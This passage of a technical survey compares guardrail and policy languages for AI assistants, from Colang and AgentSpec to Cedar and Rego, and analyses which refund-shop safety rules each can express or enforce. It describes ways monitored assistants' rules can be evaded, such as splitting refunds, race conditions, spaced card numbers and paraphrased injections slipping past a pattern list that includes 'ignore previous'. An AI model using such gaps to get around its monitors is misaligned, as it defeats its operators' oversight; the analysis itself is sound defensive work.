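The language is deliberately small. It has comparisons, `and`, `or`, `not`, addition and subtraction, but no multiplication or division, so calculating a 15% restocking fee requires host code. Agentforce's new version has been generally available since February 2026. In April, Salesforce released the language's specification, grammar, parser and compiler as open source but kept control of the language itself, according to its *TDX 2026 Roundup* (2026). The list of released parts does not include the engine that runs the compiled script, so outside reviewers can study how a script compiles but have to trust Salesforce about how it runs.

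Rasa now uses a similar gate. Release 3.21.0 (October 20, 2026) includes a beta of Mantle, a new engine that runs alongside the flow-based one. Rasa's *Skills* describes a format in which a developer starts with a folder of plain-English instructions and adds binding conditions where mistakes would be serious. In its card replacement example for a bank, a `requires` line hides the `lock_card` tool until the customer has selected a card, and another keeps the whole skill inactive until the stored value `authenticated` is true. Developers can also write an "ordered block", whose steps the engine runs in sequence, although the model decides when to start it.

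Rasa still maintains flows, but they may not be its main format for much longer. The assistant that helps customers build in Rasa's Studio now creates Mantle projects. Rasa's older open-source toolkit is in maintenance mode.

### AgentSpec

Flow languages lay out a whole task, whereas a rule can protect a single tool and leave everything else to the model. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, introduced a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The shop could write Rule 2 like this:

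```text
rule @large_refund
trigger
  issue_refund
check
  refund_above(200)
  !staff_approved
enforce
  invoke_action(tool=transfer_to_human)
  stop
end
```

When the model is about to call `issue_refund`, AgentSpec pauses the assistant and evaluates the two predicates. The exclamation mark means "not". If the refund is above $200 and no staff member has approved it, AgentSpec transfers the conversation and ends the run. Otherwise, the refund goes ahead.

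The grammar fits in about ten lines. A program has one or more rules, each with one event, any number of predicates and at least one enforcement. The event can be a planned action, a change in the surroundings, the end of the task, or something specific to the application, such as a self-driving car detecting a red light. A rule takes effect only if all its predicates are true. The language has no "or", so a developer who needs one writes two rules. It also has no variables, loops or arithmetic. A Python function, `refund_above`, does even the comparison with 200, and the script supplies only the number.

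AgentSpec offers four responses to a violation:

- `stop` ends the run.
- `user_inspection` asks the user whether to proceed.
- `invoke_action` runs an action that the developer has chosen in advance.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it broke and has it plan a different action.

`user_inspection` is the wrong choice for Rule 2 because the shop's user is the customer, who would approve a $900 refund. Wang and colleagues use it in a similar example, but there the user is the assistant's owner, whom the assistant asks before sending money to anyone outside the family. A reviewer who read "user" as "a human" would think a rule with `user_inspection` was correct.

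The language can't refer directly to earlier events. Each predicate is defined as a function of the user's request and the whole trace, so the Python code behind `staff_approved` could search the conversation for an approval, but the rule itself contains only the predicate's name.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three settings. In one, they gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and wrote a rule for each category. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Acting as the user, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

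The paper reports that its rules caught over 90% of unsafe cases, but this figure apparently excludes two categories in which the agent ran code that did not contain the requested flaw. In the remaining categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Of the 31 misses, 22 involved side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through a program's timing.

The second test used an agent that carries out household tasks with a robot arm. Without rules, it completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a hazard category. With 12 rules, it completed none, and its success rate on harmless tasks fell from 59% to 54%. One rule, against pouring liquid onto anything that shouldn't get wet, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. That rule uses a single predicate, and the list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, is in the Python code. In the third test,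 rules adapted from earlier work kept a self-driving system within the law in all eight scenarios.

These are good results, but the authors wrote the rules for categories of risk they already knew about. The shop also knows the risk that Rule 2 addresses, so the experiments are more encouraging for the shop than for protecting an assistant against unforeseen dangers. Evaluating the predicates added negligible delay, taking less than 3 milliseconds on average in runs of about 10 to 25 seconds. Waiting for a person's approval or another model call would take much longer.

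AgentSpec is a research prototype with public source code. Wang and colleagues built it on LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building assistants, but designed it to work with other toolkits.

### Invariant Guardrails

A customer could get around the AgentSpec rule by asking for $150 twice. Each refund is below the limit, and the rule considers one call at a time. Invariant Guardrails, from the Swiss company Invariant Labs, makes it possible to describe several events in the rule itself:

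```text
raise "Second refund in one conversation" if:
    (first: ToolCall) -> (second: ToolCall)
    first is tool:issue_refund
    second is tool:issue_refund
```

The arrow means the second call comes after the first, with any number of other events in between. The engine searches the trace for a pair of tool calls that satisfies every line and raises an error if it finds one. This version is stricter than Rule 2 because it also blocks two refunds of $20. The developer could add a condition on the amounts.

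The rules describe forbidden patterns rather than permitted steps, so the shop doesn't have to anticipate the rest of the conversation. A developer can also test a tool's arguments against a regular expression or call ready-made detectors, some of which are machine-learning models, for things like personal data and prompt injection.

In live use, a proxy between the assistant and its model or tools can apply the rules. It can block an event that completes a forbidden pattern or only log the violation, which is useful for trying out a new rule. The security company Snyk bought Invariant Labs in June 2025, and the rule engine's source code is public.

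### RAIL and Guardrails AI

The original format of Guardrails AI, a Python library from 2023, was RAIL, short for Reliable AI Markup Language. A RAIL file lists the parts of a model's output in XML, a format that marks up text with tags, and attaches checks to each part. Rule 1 might look like this:

```text
<output>
  <string name="reply"
          format="no-card-number"
          on-fail-no-card-number="fix" />
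</output>
```

Here `no-card-number` is a validator, Python code that the shop would write and register under that name. It could search the reply for card numbers and return a corrected text with most of the digits replaced by asterisks. Instead of `fix`, the developer could choose to ask the model again, drop the value, return nothing, raise an error or only record the failure.

RAIL describes a single output, so it doesn't track earlier events. Ramnauth and colleagues add that guarantees from frameworks like this one depend on how reliable each validator is, and that many validators are learned models that make mistakes. A validator that searches for card numbers by pattern is fairly reliable.

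Guardrails AI later moved most of this work into ordinary Python. Developers now typically attach validators to an object called a `Guard`, or describe the output as a Python class and attach validators to its fields. Many ready-made validators come from a public collection, the Guardrails Hub. Reviewers probably lost little from the change, because a RAIL file contained hardly any safety logic beyond the names of Python checks and the response to each failure.

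### LMQL and constrained decoding

A validator checks text that the model has already written. LMQL, a query language that Luca Beurer-Kellner, Marc Fischer and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich introduced in 2022, can prevent the text from being written at all. (Beurer-Kellner and Fischer later co-founded Invariant Labs.) An LMQL program is a prompt with gaps for the model to fill, and a `where` clause restricts what can go into a gap. Rule 1 would look roughly like this:

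```text
"Customer: {message}\n"
"Assistant: [REPLY]" where REGEX(REPLY, r"([0-9]{0,12}[^0-9])*[0-9]{0,12}")
```

The regular expression permits any reply that never has more than twelve digits in a row. Most payment cards have fifteen or sixteen.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Before each choice, LMQL rules out any token that would make the constraint impossible to satisfy. For example, if the constraint forbids thirteen digits in a row and the reply so far ends in the twelve digits "411111111111", LMQL rules out every token that starts with a digit.

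The full number therefore never appears, even if the customer can read the reply as the model writes it. But the constraint would also cut off a parcel's tracking number, which may have 22 digits. The model would write the first twelve and then continue with something else. The customer could then receive a useless tracking number without any warning, whereas a validator could have raised an error.

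The constraint also misses "4111 1111 1111 1111", because each space starts a new run of digits. A longer expression could ignore spaces and hyphens, but it still wouldn't catch a number spelled out in words. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that such constraints mainly control the surface of a text rather than its meaning, so this kind of constraint can't enforce Rule 5.

LMQL's creators mainly wanted to make prompting more efficient and reported savings of 26% to 85% on paid models. The language saw little development after its 0.7 releases in late 2023. One practical obstacle is that LMQL has to influence the choice of each token, but companies that sell access to their models usually give outside programs little control over that choice.

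The technique has stayed in use longer than the language. Outlines, a more recent library, compiles regular expressions and schemas, which describe data formats, into similar restrictions. OpenAI and other providers now offer their own version, in which the developer supplies a schema and the provider restricts the model's tokens to fit it. For the shop, this can guarantee that the amount in a refund call is a number, but the amount may still be wrong.

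### The languages compared

The status column describes the situation in late 2026.

| Language | Unit | What it can remember | What it can do on a violation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colang | Flow of conversation events | Variables and the position in each flow | Send a fixed reply, withhold an action, run host code | Maintained; 1.0 is the default and 2.0 is in beta |
| Rasa flows | Flow of task steps | Slots and unfinished flows | Ask again, take another branch, hand over to a human, end the flow | Maintained; a newer format is in beta |
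| Agent Script | Subagent | Variables | Hide a tool, change the prompt, run an action, hand over to a human | Generally available since February 2026 |
| AgentSpec | Rule with trigger, check and enforcement | Nothing itself, but its Python predicates can read the trace | Stop, ask the user, run a chosen action, have the model reconsider | Research prototype |
| Invariant Guardrails | Forbidden pattern of events | The trace | Raise an error; a proxy can block or log the event | Source code public; Snyk bought the company in 2025 |
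| RAIL | Output field with validators | Nothing beyond the current output | Correct the text, ask the model again, drop the value, return nothing, raise an error, record the failure | Largely replaced by Guardrails AI's Python interface |
| LMQL | Prompt with restricted gaps | The text so far and program variables | Rule out the next token | Little development since 2023; similar methods are in wide use |

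## Which safety rules can each kind of language express?

Guardrail languages fall into six classes of increasing expressiveness, from tests on a single event to general programs. Each class can express everything the weaker classes can, plus at least one more rule. For a fair comparison, we assume that predicates perform only simple tests, such as comparing a number with a limit, checking a tool's name or matching a regular expression. If a predicate can be a Python function that reads the whole trace, as in AgentSpec, even the weakest language can express any rule that Python can.

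### Tests on one event

A language in the weakest class tests each event separately and allows a trace if every event passes. Rule 1 (never show a full card number) fits, because a regular expression can search a single reply. Rule 2 (no refund above $200 without a human) also fits, provided the refund call has a field that records the approval:

```text
forbid issue_refund if amount > 200 and not approved_by_human
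```

If the approval is a separate, earlier event, Rule 2 becomes a rule about order, like Rule 3. This class can't express either rule, because separate tests give the same verdict whatever order the events come in. It also can't express running totals, which is why two $150 refunds could get past the AgentSpec rule.

Much current practice seems to be in or near this class. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons.

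### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, adds operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Many versions also have "once", meaning "at some earlier point". With these, Rule 3 takes one line, in which the arrow means "implies":

```text
always (issue_refund -> once identity_verified)
```

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of the same shape to require that an agent validate its output files before passing them on.

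LTLf can't count in cycles, though. Suppose the shop requires a disclaimer on every second reply and makes it optional on the others. If the first ten replies carry disclaimers, the eleventh can omit one, but if the first eleven do, the twelfth can't. So a correct formula would have to detect whether a run of replies with disclaimers has even or odd length.

No formula can do this for runs of every length. The reason is that any formula's verdict on "some Ds, then a P" stops changing once there are enough Ds, which one can show by building formulas up from their parts:

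- A formula without temporal operators depends only on the first reply, which is a D as soon as there is at least one.
- "Next f" gives the verdict of f on a run with one D fewer, so it settles one D later than f.
- "f until g" is true if g is true now, or if f is true now and "f until g" is true one step later. Take a run long enough that f and g have both settled, and add a D at the front. If g is true, the formula is true for both runs. If g is false, the longer run needs f to be true now and the shorter run to satisfy the formula. But the shorter run can satisfy it only if f is true, so the two verdicts agree.

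"Always" and "eventually" can be written using "until", so they don't let the logic express any more rules. Operators about the past don't either. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025), crediting Kamp and McNaughton and Papert, notes that temporal logic with both past and future operators defines exactly the star-free languages. These are the sets of sequences that regular expressions can describe using "not" but without the star, the operator for "repeat any number of times".

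The counterexample works only because the other replies are unconstrained. If they had to be plain, P and D would strictly alternate, and LTLf could require that the first reply be plain, that a D follow every P, and that a P follow every D. The shop could also cap conversations at 100 replies and list all 50 positions with nested "next" operators, but the resulting formula would be hard to review.

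### Finite automata

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as events arrive. Two working states, "free" and "due", are enough for the disclaimer rule. Each reply switches the automaton to the other state, and a reply without a disclaimer in the "due" state is a violation.

Finite automata define the same sets of traces as regular expressions, and *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) notes that LTLf is strictly weaker than both. Regular expressions are awkward for writing rules, partly because they have no direct way to say "and" or "not". A logic called LDLf therefore merges them with LTLf. In the notation that *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) uses, a regular expression in square brackets describes a stretch of the trace, and the condition after it has to hold wherever such a stretch ends. For a trace containing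 only replies, the disclaimer rule would be:

```text
[ (reply; reply)*; reply; plain_reply ] false
```

The semicolon means "followed by". Since "false" never holds, the formula forbids any dialogue from opening with an odd number of replies followed by a plain reply.

A finite automaton can't enforce "refunds never outnumber purchases" unless the number of purchases is bounded. Suppose one with N states could. Histories of 0, 1, and so on up to N purchases make N + 1 histories, so at least two of them, with i purchases and a larger number j, must end in the same state. The rule allows j refunds after j purchases but not after i, yet the automaton must accept both or reject both. If the shop limited customers to 20 purchases, 21 states and one more for violations would be enough.

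Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), argues that finite memory is not a limitation in practice, because real security policies seem to need only modest storage. That is probably right for running a rule, but analyzing one is harder. If a rule has a counter that goes up to a million, an analysis tool has to consider a million states unless it can reason about the counter arithmetically.

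### Automata with stored values

Rule 4 (refund only to the payment method found in the order lookup, and never more than was paid) fails for a similar reason. With N states and N + 1 possible payment methods, two lookups that return different methods must leave the automaton in the same state. It then can't tell which of the two the refund should go to. The remedy is to add registers, each of which holds a value from an earlier event for later comparison:

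```text
on order_lookup:
  method := event.method
  paid := event.amount
on issue_refund:
  require event.method == method and event.amount <= paid
```

If the registers start empty, a refund before any lookup also fails. After a lookup returns "$140, paid by Visa", a $140 refund to that Visa passes, but one to a Mastercard fails.

Li and colleagues describe a comparable rule that requires an agent to validate a file before a later step uses that same file. They say AgentSpec lacks the memory for rules like this. Its rule language does lack that memory, but the Python predicates behind it do not.

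Registers make a script only slightly harder to analyze, as long as the script only compares values. A tool can ignore the actual amounts and track which values are equal and which are larger, and a fixed number of registers allows only finitely many such patterns. Equivalence of two such scripts is therefore still decidable, provided each event leads to exactly one next state.

The script above allows two $140 refunds on the same $140 order, because each one passes the check. The shop could prevent this by permitting only one refund per order, which takes one extra state. If it wants to allow partial refunds, the script has to subtract each refund from `paid`, which is arithmetic on a stored value. A script that can count with two stored numbers is a general program, as the Colang example below illustrates.

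### Recursive rules

Suppose the shop forbids refunds based on anything derived, even indirectly, from an untrusted document. The assistant might summarize a customer's PDF, copy a reference number from the summary into a table, and use the table to fill in a refund call.

An automaton with a fixed number of registers can run out of them. If the PDF contains more reference numbers than the automaton has registers, at least one isn't stored. The automaton then can't tell a refund that uses that number from one that uses a harmless number it also hasn't stored. Invariant's arrows avoid this problem because the engine searches the whole trace, but each pattern has a fixed number of steps, so a pattern for "document, summary, refund" misses "document, summary, table, refund".

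A recursive rule can apply to its own results, so it follows chains of any length:

```text
untrusted(X) if external_document(X)
untrusted(Y) if made_from(Y, X) and untrusted(X)
forbid issue_refund(X) if untrusted(X)
```

The engine repeats the second line until it finds no new untrusted items. This always ends, because a trace with 50 items can contain at most 50 untrusted ones. Supplying accurate `made_from` facts is hard when a language model has read the document.

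Recursive rules that can also refer to positions in the trace can enforce "refunds never outnumber purchases" by pairing each refund with a different earlier purchase, much as a parser pairs closing brackets with opening ones. But such rules can also encode any context-free grammar (the kind that describes the syntax of most programming languages), and no algorithm can decide in general whether two context-free grammars describe the same sequences. It is therefore also undecidable in general whether two sets of these rules are equivalent, even though running either set on a trace always finishes.

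### General programs

A script in a general-purpose language can enforce any rule that a computer can check. But no tool can decide whether two arbitrary scripts are equivalent, even if every check finishes quickly. For any program M, suppose script A allows every event, while script B responds to the nth event by running M for n steps and blocking the event if M has finished by then. The scripts are equivalent exactly when M never finishes. A tool that could always decide whether they are equivalent would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

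A monitor can still run such a script, since it has to judge only the current trace. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) cites a result by Hamlen, Schneider and Morrisett that monitors with access to a program's source can enforce strictly more properties than static analysis can.

Colang 2.0 appears to belong in this class. NVIDIA's *Flow control* documents `while` loops, branches and flows that return values like functions, and NVIDIA's *Working with Variables & Expressions* lists integers, arithmetic and comparisons. Whether a flow can call itself doesn't matter here, because loops are enough. In 1961 Marvin Minsky proved that two counters suffice to simulate any computer program, given instructions that add one, subtract one, and choose the next instruction according to whether a counter is zero. Colang can express all of these:

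```text
flow run machine $a $b
  $line = 1
  while $line > 0
    if $line == 1
      $a = $a + 1
      $line = 2
    elif $line == 2
      if $b == 0
        $line = 0
      else
        $b = $b - 1
        $line = 1
  return $a
```

Here `$a` and `$b` are the counters, and `$line` is the number of the current instruction. Instruction 1 adds one to `$a`. Instruction 2 stops if `$b` is zero, and otherwise subtracts one from it and goes back to instruction 1. If `$a` starts at 3 and `$b` at 2, the flow returns 6. A developer could translate any two-counter machine in the same way, with one branch per instruction. A tool that could decide, for every Colang 2.0 script, whether it ever reaches its refund line could therefore solve the halting problem.

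This is an inference from the documented features, not a claim by NVIDIA. It assumes that Colang's integers can grow without limit, as Python's can. The runtime may also cap long computations. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.colang.runtime* lists a `max_events` setting of 500 but doesn't explain what it limits, and the 2.0 runtime builds on the same code, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.colang.v2_x.runtime.runtime*. If the cap applies to each message separately, a script could get around it by executing one instruction per message. A cap on the whole conversation would make such questions decidable in principle.

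Leaving loops out of a language isn't enough to keep it analyzable, because the same trick lets the conversation act as the loop. Agent Script has variables, conditions, addition and subtraction, so it is probably in this class too. Individual scripts may still be easy to analyze. For example, the Colang 2.0 flow that waits for an identity check and then a refund request uses no arithmetic, and for Rule 3 it is a small finite automaton.

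### What a monitor can enforce by blocking

A language may express a rule that no monitor can enforce. For example, "the customer eventually gets an answer" can be written as a short LTLf formula, but a monitor can't make that happen by blocking.

Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has only the trace so far, which restricts the rules it can enforce in three ways:

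- The rule must judge each trace by itself, without reference to other traces.
- If a trace breaks the rule, every continuation of it must break the rule too. The monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later event will repair it, because the program might stop first.
- Every violation must show up after finitely many events.

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which require that some specific bad thing never happens. Basin (2012) gives history-based access control as an example. Rule 3 is of that kind, and the bad thing is a refund with no identity check before it.

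Some safety properties are still unenforceable. "No customer waits more than 30 seconds for a reply" is violated at a definite moment, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about a maximum waiting time for any shared resource, and notes that a limit in program steps would be enforceable, because the monitor can stop the program from taking more steps. Similarly, Rule 1 can cover only what the assistant shows, because a monitor can't keep customers from typing their own card numbers.

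Schneider's analysis also has two consequences for writing scripts. Monitors that run side by side enforce all their rules together, so the shop can write and review each rule separately. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the one the shop wanted, so a language limited to single events could guarantee Rule 3 by forbidding all refunds. An assistant that never does anything satisfies all five rules, so a more expressive language is useful partly because it lets the shop enforce them while blocking less.

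The rule about eventually getting an answer fails Schneider's second condition. A customer who has waited through 40 messages might get an answer in the next one, so no finite trace breaks the rule for good. Blocking an event also can't create an answer. In Schneider's online commerce example, a monitor stops a seller from doing anything except deliver what a customer has paid for, but the seller can still do nothing. Li and colleagues check obligations like this when a run ends, which can reveal a failure but is too late to prevent it.

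### What a monitor gains by changing events

Many guardrails can change messages as well as block them, for example by masking card numbers or sending a substitute reply. Ligatti and colleagues model such monitors as edit automata, which can hold back events and insert new ones. They prove that edit automata can enforce more than safety properties, which contradicted what they describe as a common belief among security researchers.

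Suppose the shop requires an audit entry for every refund but lets the assistant write the entry before or after paying. A monitor that can only block has to refuse any refund that comes before its entry, even though the entry might follow. An edit automaton can tell the assistant that the refund has gone through, hold it until the entry arrives, and then release both.

Edit automata can enforce any "renewal property" that the empty trace satisfies and that a program can check on finite traces. In a renewal property, an endless trace is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid. The audit rule has this form if the assistant finishes each refund and its audit entry before starting the next refund. When every run eventually ends, as customer chats do, every property is a renewal property, so in theory an edit automaton could enforce almost any rule.

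In practice, the monitor can't hold back events that need a response from the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of sending an email. A monitor can't simulate sending it, wait for the answer, and then block it. The shop has the same problem if the assistant needs a receipt number from the payment system before it can confirm the refund. If the monitor supplies a fake number and the assistant passes it on, the customer has false information that the monitor can't retract. The extra power is therefore most useful for replies and log entries, which a monitor can hold or rewrite without needing an outside response.

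A monitor that can insert events and has its own clock can also guarantee that a waiting customer gets a reply, for example by sending "Sorry, I can't help with that" after 30 seconds. It could guarantee an answer to the customer's question only if it had that answer.

### Rules that compare conversations

Some rules fail Schneider's first condition because they depend on more than one trace. Suppose the shop assigns each customer a secret fraud score, and the assistant tells one customer, "Your refund will take five days." If the assistant tells everyone five days, the reply reveals nothing about the score. If it tells customers with low scores two days, the reply reveals that this customer's score is high. The conversation is the same in both cases, so a monitor that checks only this conversation can't detect the leak.

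Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call rules like this hyperproperties. An ordinary rule is a set of allowed traces, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems, each represented by all the traces it can produce. Their main example is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. They also classify a limit on the average response time across all runs as a hyperproperty, although a limit on the average within each run is an ordinary rule.

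Monitors can enforce a stricter substitute. Schneider discusses a rule that forbids sending messages after reading a file. This rule depends on a single trace and is easy to express in LTLf. The equivalent for the shop would forbid any reply after the assistant looks up the fraud score. That stops the leak through replies, but it makes the score useless in any conversation that has to continue.

To state the original requirement, a developer needs a language that can refer to several traces. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) extended temporal logic so that a formula can express a condition on every pair of traces. The shop could also test for leaks by running the same conversation many times with high and low scores and comparing the replies. A consistent difference would be evidence of a leak, but finding no difference wouldn't rule one out.

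### Legal advice in every class

All six classes combine predicates, and more powerful classes combine them in more ways, but none supplies a predicate for legal advice. Once the shop has one, Rule 5 ("no reply is legal advice") is about as simple as a rule can be, because it tests one event at a time. Temporal logic could express a rule like "after two borderline replies, hand over to a human", but that rule would still depend on judging whether a reply was borderline.

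General programs are only a partial exception. A judge model is a program, so this class contains checkers for Rule 5, but nobody knows how to write a good one by hand. There is also no precise set of traces for a checker to match. "You have 30 days to return it" is shop policy, and "You would probably win in small claims court" is legal advice, but lawyers could disagree about "The law may give you longer than 30 days". The shop settles such cases when it chooses a judge model and a prompt, mostly without looking at the cases.

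Every rule has a smaller version of this gap. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its predicate covers every way to send one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. The shop can narrow such gaps by listing the cases it missed, but for Rule 5 it would have to list most of the ways people talk about the law.

In the table, Rule 2 assumes that the refund call records any human approval, and Rule 4 assumes one refund per order. The last row assumes simple predicates.

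| | Single-event tests | LTLf | Finite automata | Automata with registers | Recursive rules | General programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: no full card number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule 2: $200 limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule 3: verify before refund | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule 4: refund matches the order | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
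| Rule 5: no legal advice | Needs a judge model | Needs a judge model | Needs a judge model | Needs a judge model | Needs a judge model | Needs a judge model |
| Disclaimer on every second reply | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds never outnumber purchases | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing derived from an untrusted document | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equivalence of two scripts decidable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if each event leads to one next state | Not in general | No |

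## How do the policy languages Cedar, Rego and CEL compare?

Developers originally used Cedar, Rego and CEL (the Common Expression Language) to control which people and programs could access which data, and now also use them to check an assistant's tool calls. None of the three keeps a record of the conversation, so a rule about the order of events works only if another program supplies the history.

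In policy as code, an application queries a separate engine to check whether a principal (a person or program) may take an action on a resource. For a refund, the principal could be the customer, the action `issue_refund` and the resource order 1042. The application can include context, such as the refund amount. The engine returns "allow" or "deny", and the application enforces the decision. The engine can't block a refund itself, so any code that pays customers without querying it is unguarded.

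The alternative to a policy language is to write access checks into the application's code. *Cedar* points out that a programmer can easily leave out a "not" in those checks, and that an auditor has to read the code to find out who can do what.

### Permit, forbid and default deny

In Cedar, the shop could write Rules 2 and 3 like this:

```text
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
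  resource
) when {
  context.amount <= 200 || context.approvedByHuman
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) unless {
  context has identityVerified && context.identityVerified
};
```

The engine allows a request if at least one `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does. A verified customer's $140 refund passes. A $300 refund without approval fails because no `permit` covers it, and an unverified customer's $140 refund fails because `forbid` overrides `permit`. The engine would also refuse an order lookup because the shop hasn't written a `permit` for it.

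The override gives Cedar an advantage over the Colang refund flow, which enforces Rule 3 only on refunds that go through that flow. If another developer adds a `permit` for refunds on canceled orders, the `forbid` still applies to those refunds.

The test `context has identityVerified` prevents a refund from going through when the application forgets to send `identityVerified`. Cedar applies a policy only if its condition evaluates to true, and reading a missing attribute is an error. Without the `has` test, a missing `identityVerified` would cause an error in the `forbid` policy, so the engine would skip that policy and allow the refund. In the `permit` policy, a missing value can only lead to a denial. Cedar's validator can catch a missing `has` test if the developer has declared the attribute optional in a schema, which lists the data that requests may contain. But validation is optional,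 according to Cedar's documentation.

Cedar has no loops, and its policies can't change any data, so every evaluation finishes and the order of the policies doesn't matter. A policy can add and subtract integers and multiply them by a constant, which is enough to check a 15% restocking fee with a condition like `100 * context.amount <= 85 * context.paid`.

Cedar's designers wrote a model of the language in Lean and proved that default deny and the override always hold. Applications use a separate engine written in Rust. The designers test this engine on random inputs, partly by comparing its results with the model's, and have found nearly two dozen bugs this way.

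### What changes when the limit rises to $250?

Suppose the shop changes the 200 in its policy to 250 and wants to know exactly which requests this affects. Cedar's analysis tool translates both versions into formulas and gives them to an SMT solver:

```text
old:  verified and (amount <= 200 or approved)
new:  verified and (amount <= 250 or approved)
find: a request on which old and new disagree
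```

The solver could return the example of a $225 refund for a verified customer without human approval. Any whole-dollar amount from $201 to $250 would work. If the customer were unverified, both versions would deny the refund, and if a human had approved it, both would allow it. A test suite with refunds of $100 and $300 would miss the change because both versions treat those amounts the same way.

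The tool can also check separately whether each version allows everything the other does. Here, the new version allows everything the old one did and more.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives a less obvious example. A bulk discount policy excludes limited-edition products, and an edit narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The edited policy allows an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old policy blocked, even though the extra condition looks stricter.

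These checks compare policies with one another, so they can't show whether a policy matches what its author meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its policy tests `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. The solver would find the difference if it were given a second version with `<=`, but someone would first have to write that version correctly.

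A mistake in the translation into logic could also make the analysis wrong. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) reduced this risk by proving five analyses correct in Lean. The analyses check whether a policy set denies everything, allows everything, allows all that another set allows, is equivalent to another set, or has no allowed requests in common with it. If the tool reports that two sets are equivalent, they are, and any difference it reports is real. The proofs assume the solver works correctly. The underlying framework took about 660 hours to build and prove, after which the five analyses took one working day.

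Torlak tried a demonstration tool on eight example applications from Cedar's developers. The typical query took less than 60 milliseconds, and the tool found redundant or overlapping policies in three applications. The examples came from people who know the language well, which suggests that such mistakes are easy to make. AWS runs a Rust version of the analyses in production and tests it against the Lean version every day. The proofs cover only the Lean version, so confidence in the production service depends partly on those tests.

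### Passing history in as an attribute

Cedar keeps no history, so the Rule 3 policy is only as reliable as the application code that sets `identityVerified`. That code must also reset the value if a different customer takes over the chat.

The shop can also pass in attributes for rules that need more memory. For Rule 4, the application could pass along the payment method and amount from the order lookup, and the policy could compare them with the refund call. In effect, the application holds the registers and Cedar performs a single-event test. To stop a customer from getting two $150 refunds without approval, the application could also send the total refunded so far:

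```text
context.amount + context.refundedSoFar <= 200
```

A solver can prove that the policy never allows an unapproved refund that would take the reported total above $200. But if two refund requests arrive at the same time, the application may report a total of $0 with each. Cedar would correctly allow both, and the customer would get $300.

### Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine. It developed from Datalog, a language of logical rules for querying databases, and it can search through lists and nested data. Cedar's searches are limited to checking membership in sets and groups. With Rego, the application can therefore send the whole trace and let the policy look for the identity check:

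```text
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.tool == "issue_refund"
  some event in input.trace
  event.tool == "verify_customer"
  event.result == "success"
}
```

The refund is allowed if some earlier event satisfies the last two lines. A reviewer can see in the policy itself what counts as verification, and the application only has to report events accurately. Rego has no built-in concept of allowing or denying, so the policy writer has to define `allow` and set its default value, as in the first line.

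Although Rego has roots in Datalog, it doesn't permit recursion, and OPA rejects any rule that depends on itself. *Cedar* describes Rego as having recursive rules, but the paper's own Rego policies use the built-in function `graph.reachable` to follow chains of group membership. The shop could use that function to find everything derived from an untrusted document, if the application supplied the links between items.

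The Cedar paper argues that a Rego analyzer would be hard to build because the equivalence of Datalog programs is undecidable. That result depends on recursion, which Rego doesn't allow, so it doesn't directly apply. The conclusion still seems right, because Rego rules can use "not" and search data of any size. This is enough to express ordinary database queries, whose equivalence is also undecidable.

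Rego policies can also fetch data from a web server during evaluation, using the built-in function `http.send`, so the same policy and request can produce different decisions. Developers can add their own built-in functions in host code.

A 2026 example from Quarkus, a Java framework, uses both Rego's text functions and a custom built-in to detect prompt injection. The policy lists 30 phrases, such as "ignore previous", and 12 regular expressions, each with a weight of at least 0.8. A message's score is the highest weight among its matches, and the policy blocks anything above 0.7. It also lists 24 weaker signals, such as "password", with weights of up to 0.5. If a message matches only those, the policy calls `llm_score`, a Java function that gets the score from a language model.

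The pattern matching takes less than a millisecond and always gives the same result, but it is crude. The policy would block a customer who writes "I have a special code for free returns", because "special code" matches an expression meant to catch requests for secrets. It would allow "pay no attention to what you were told earlier" without consulting the model, because no pattern matches it. Patterns would probably do even worse on Rule 5. A list that included "sue" would also match "issue", and matching only whole words would still miss "take them to court".

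### The 2024 speed comparison

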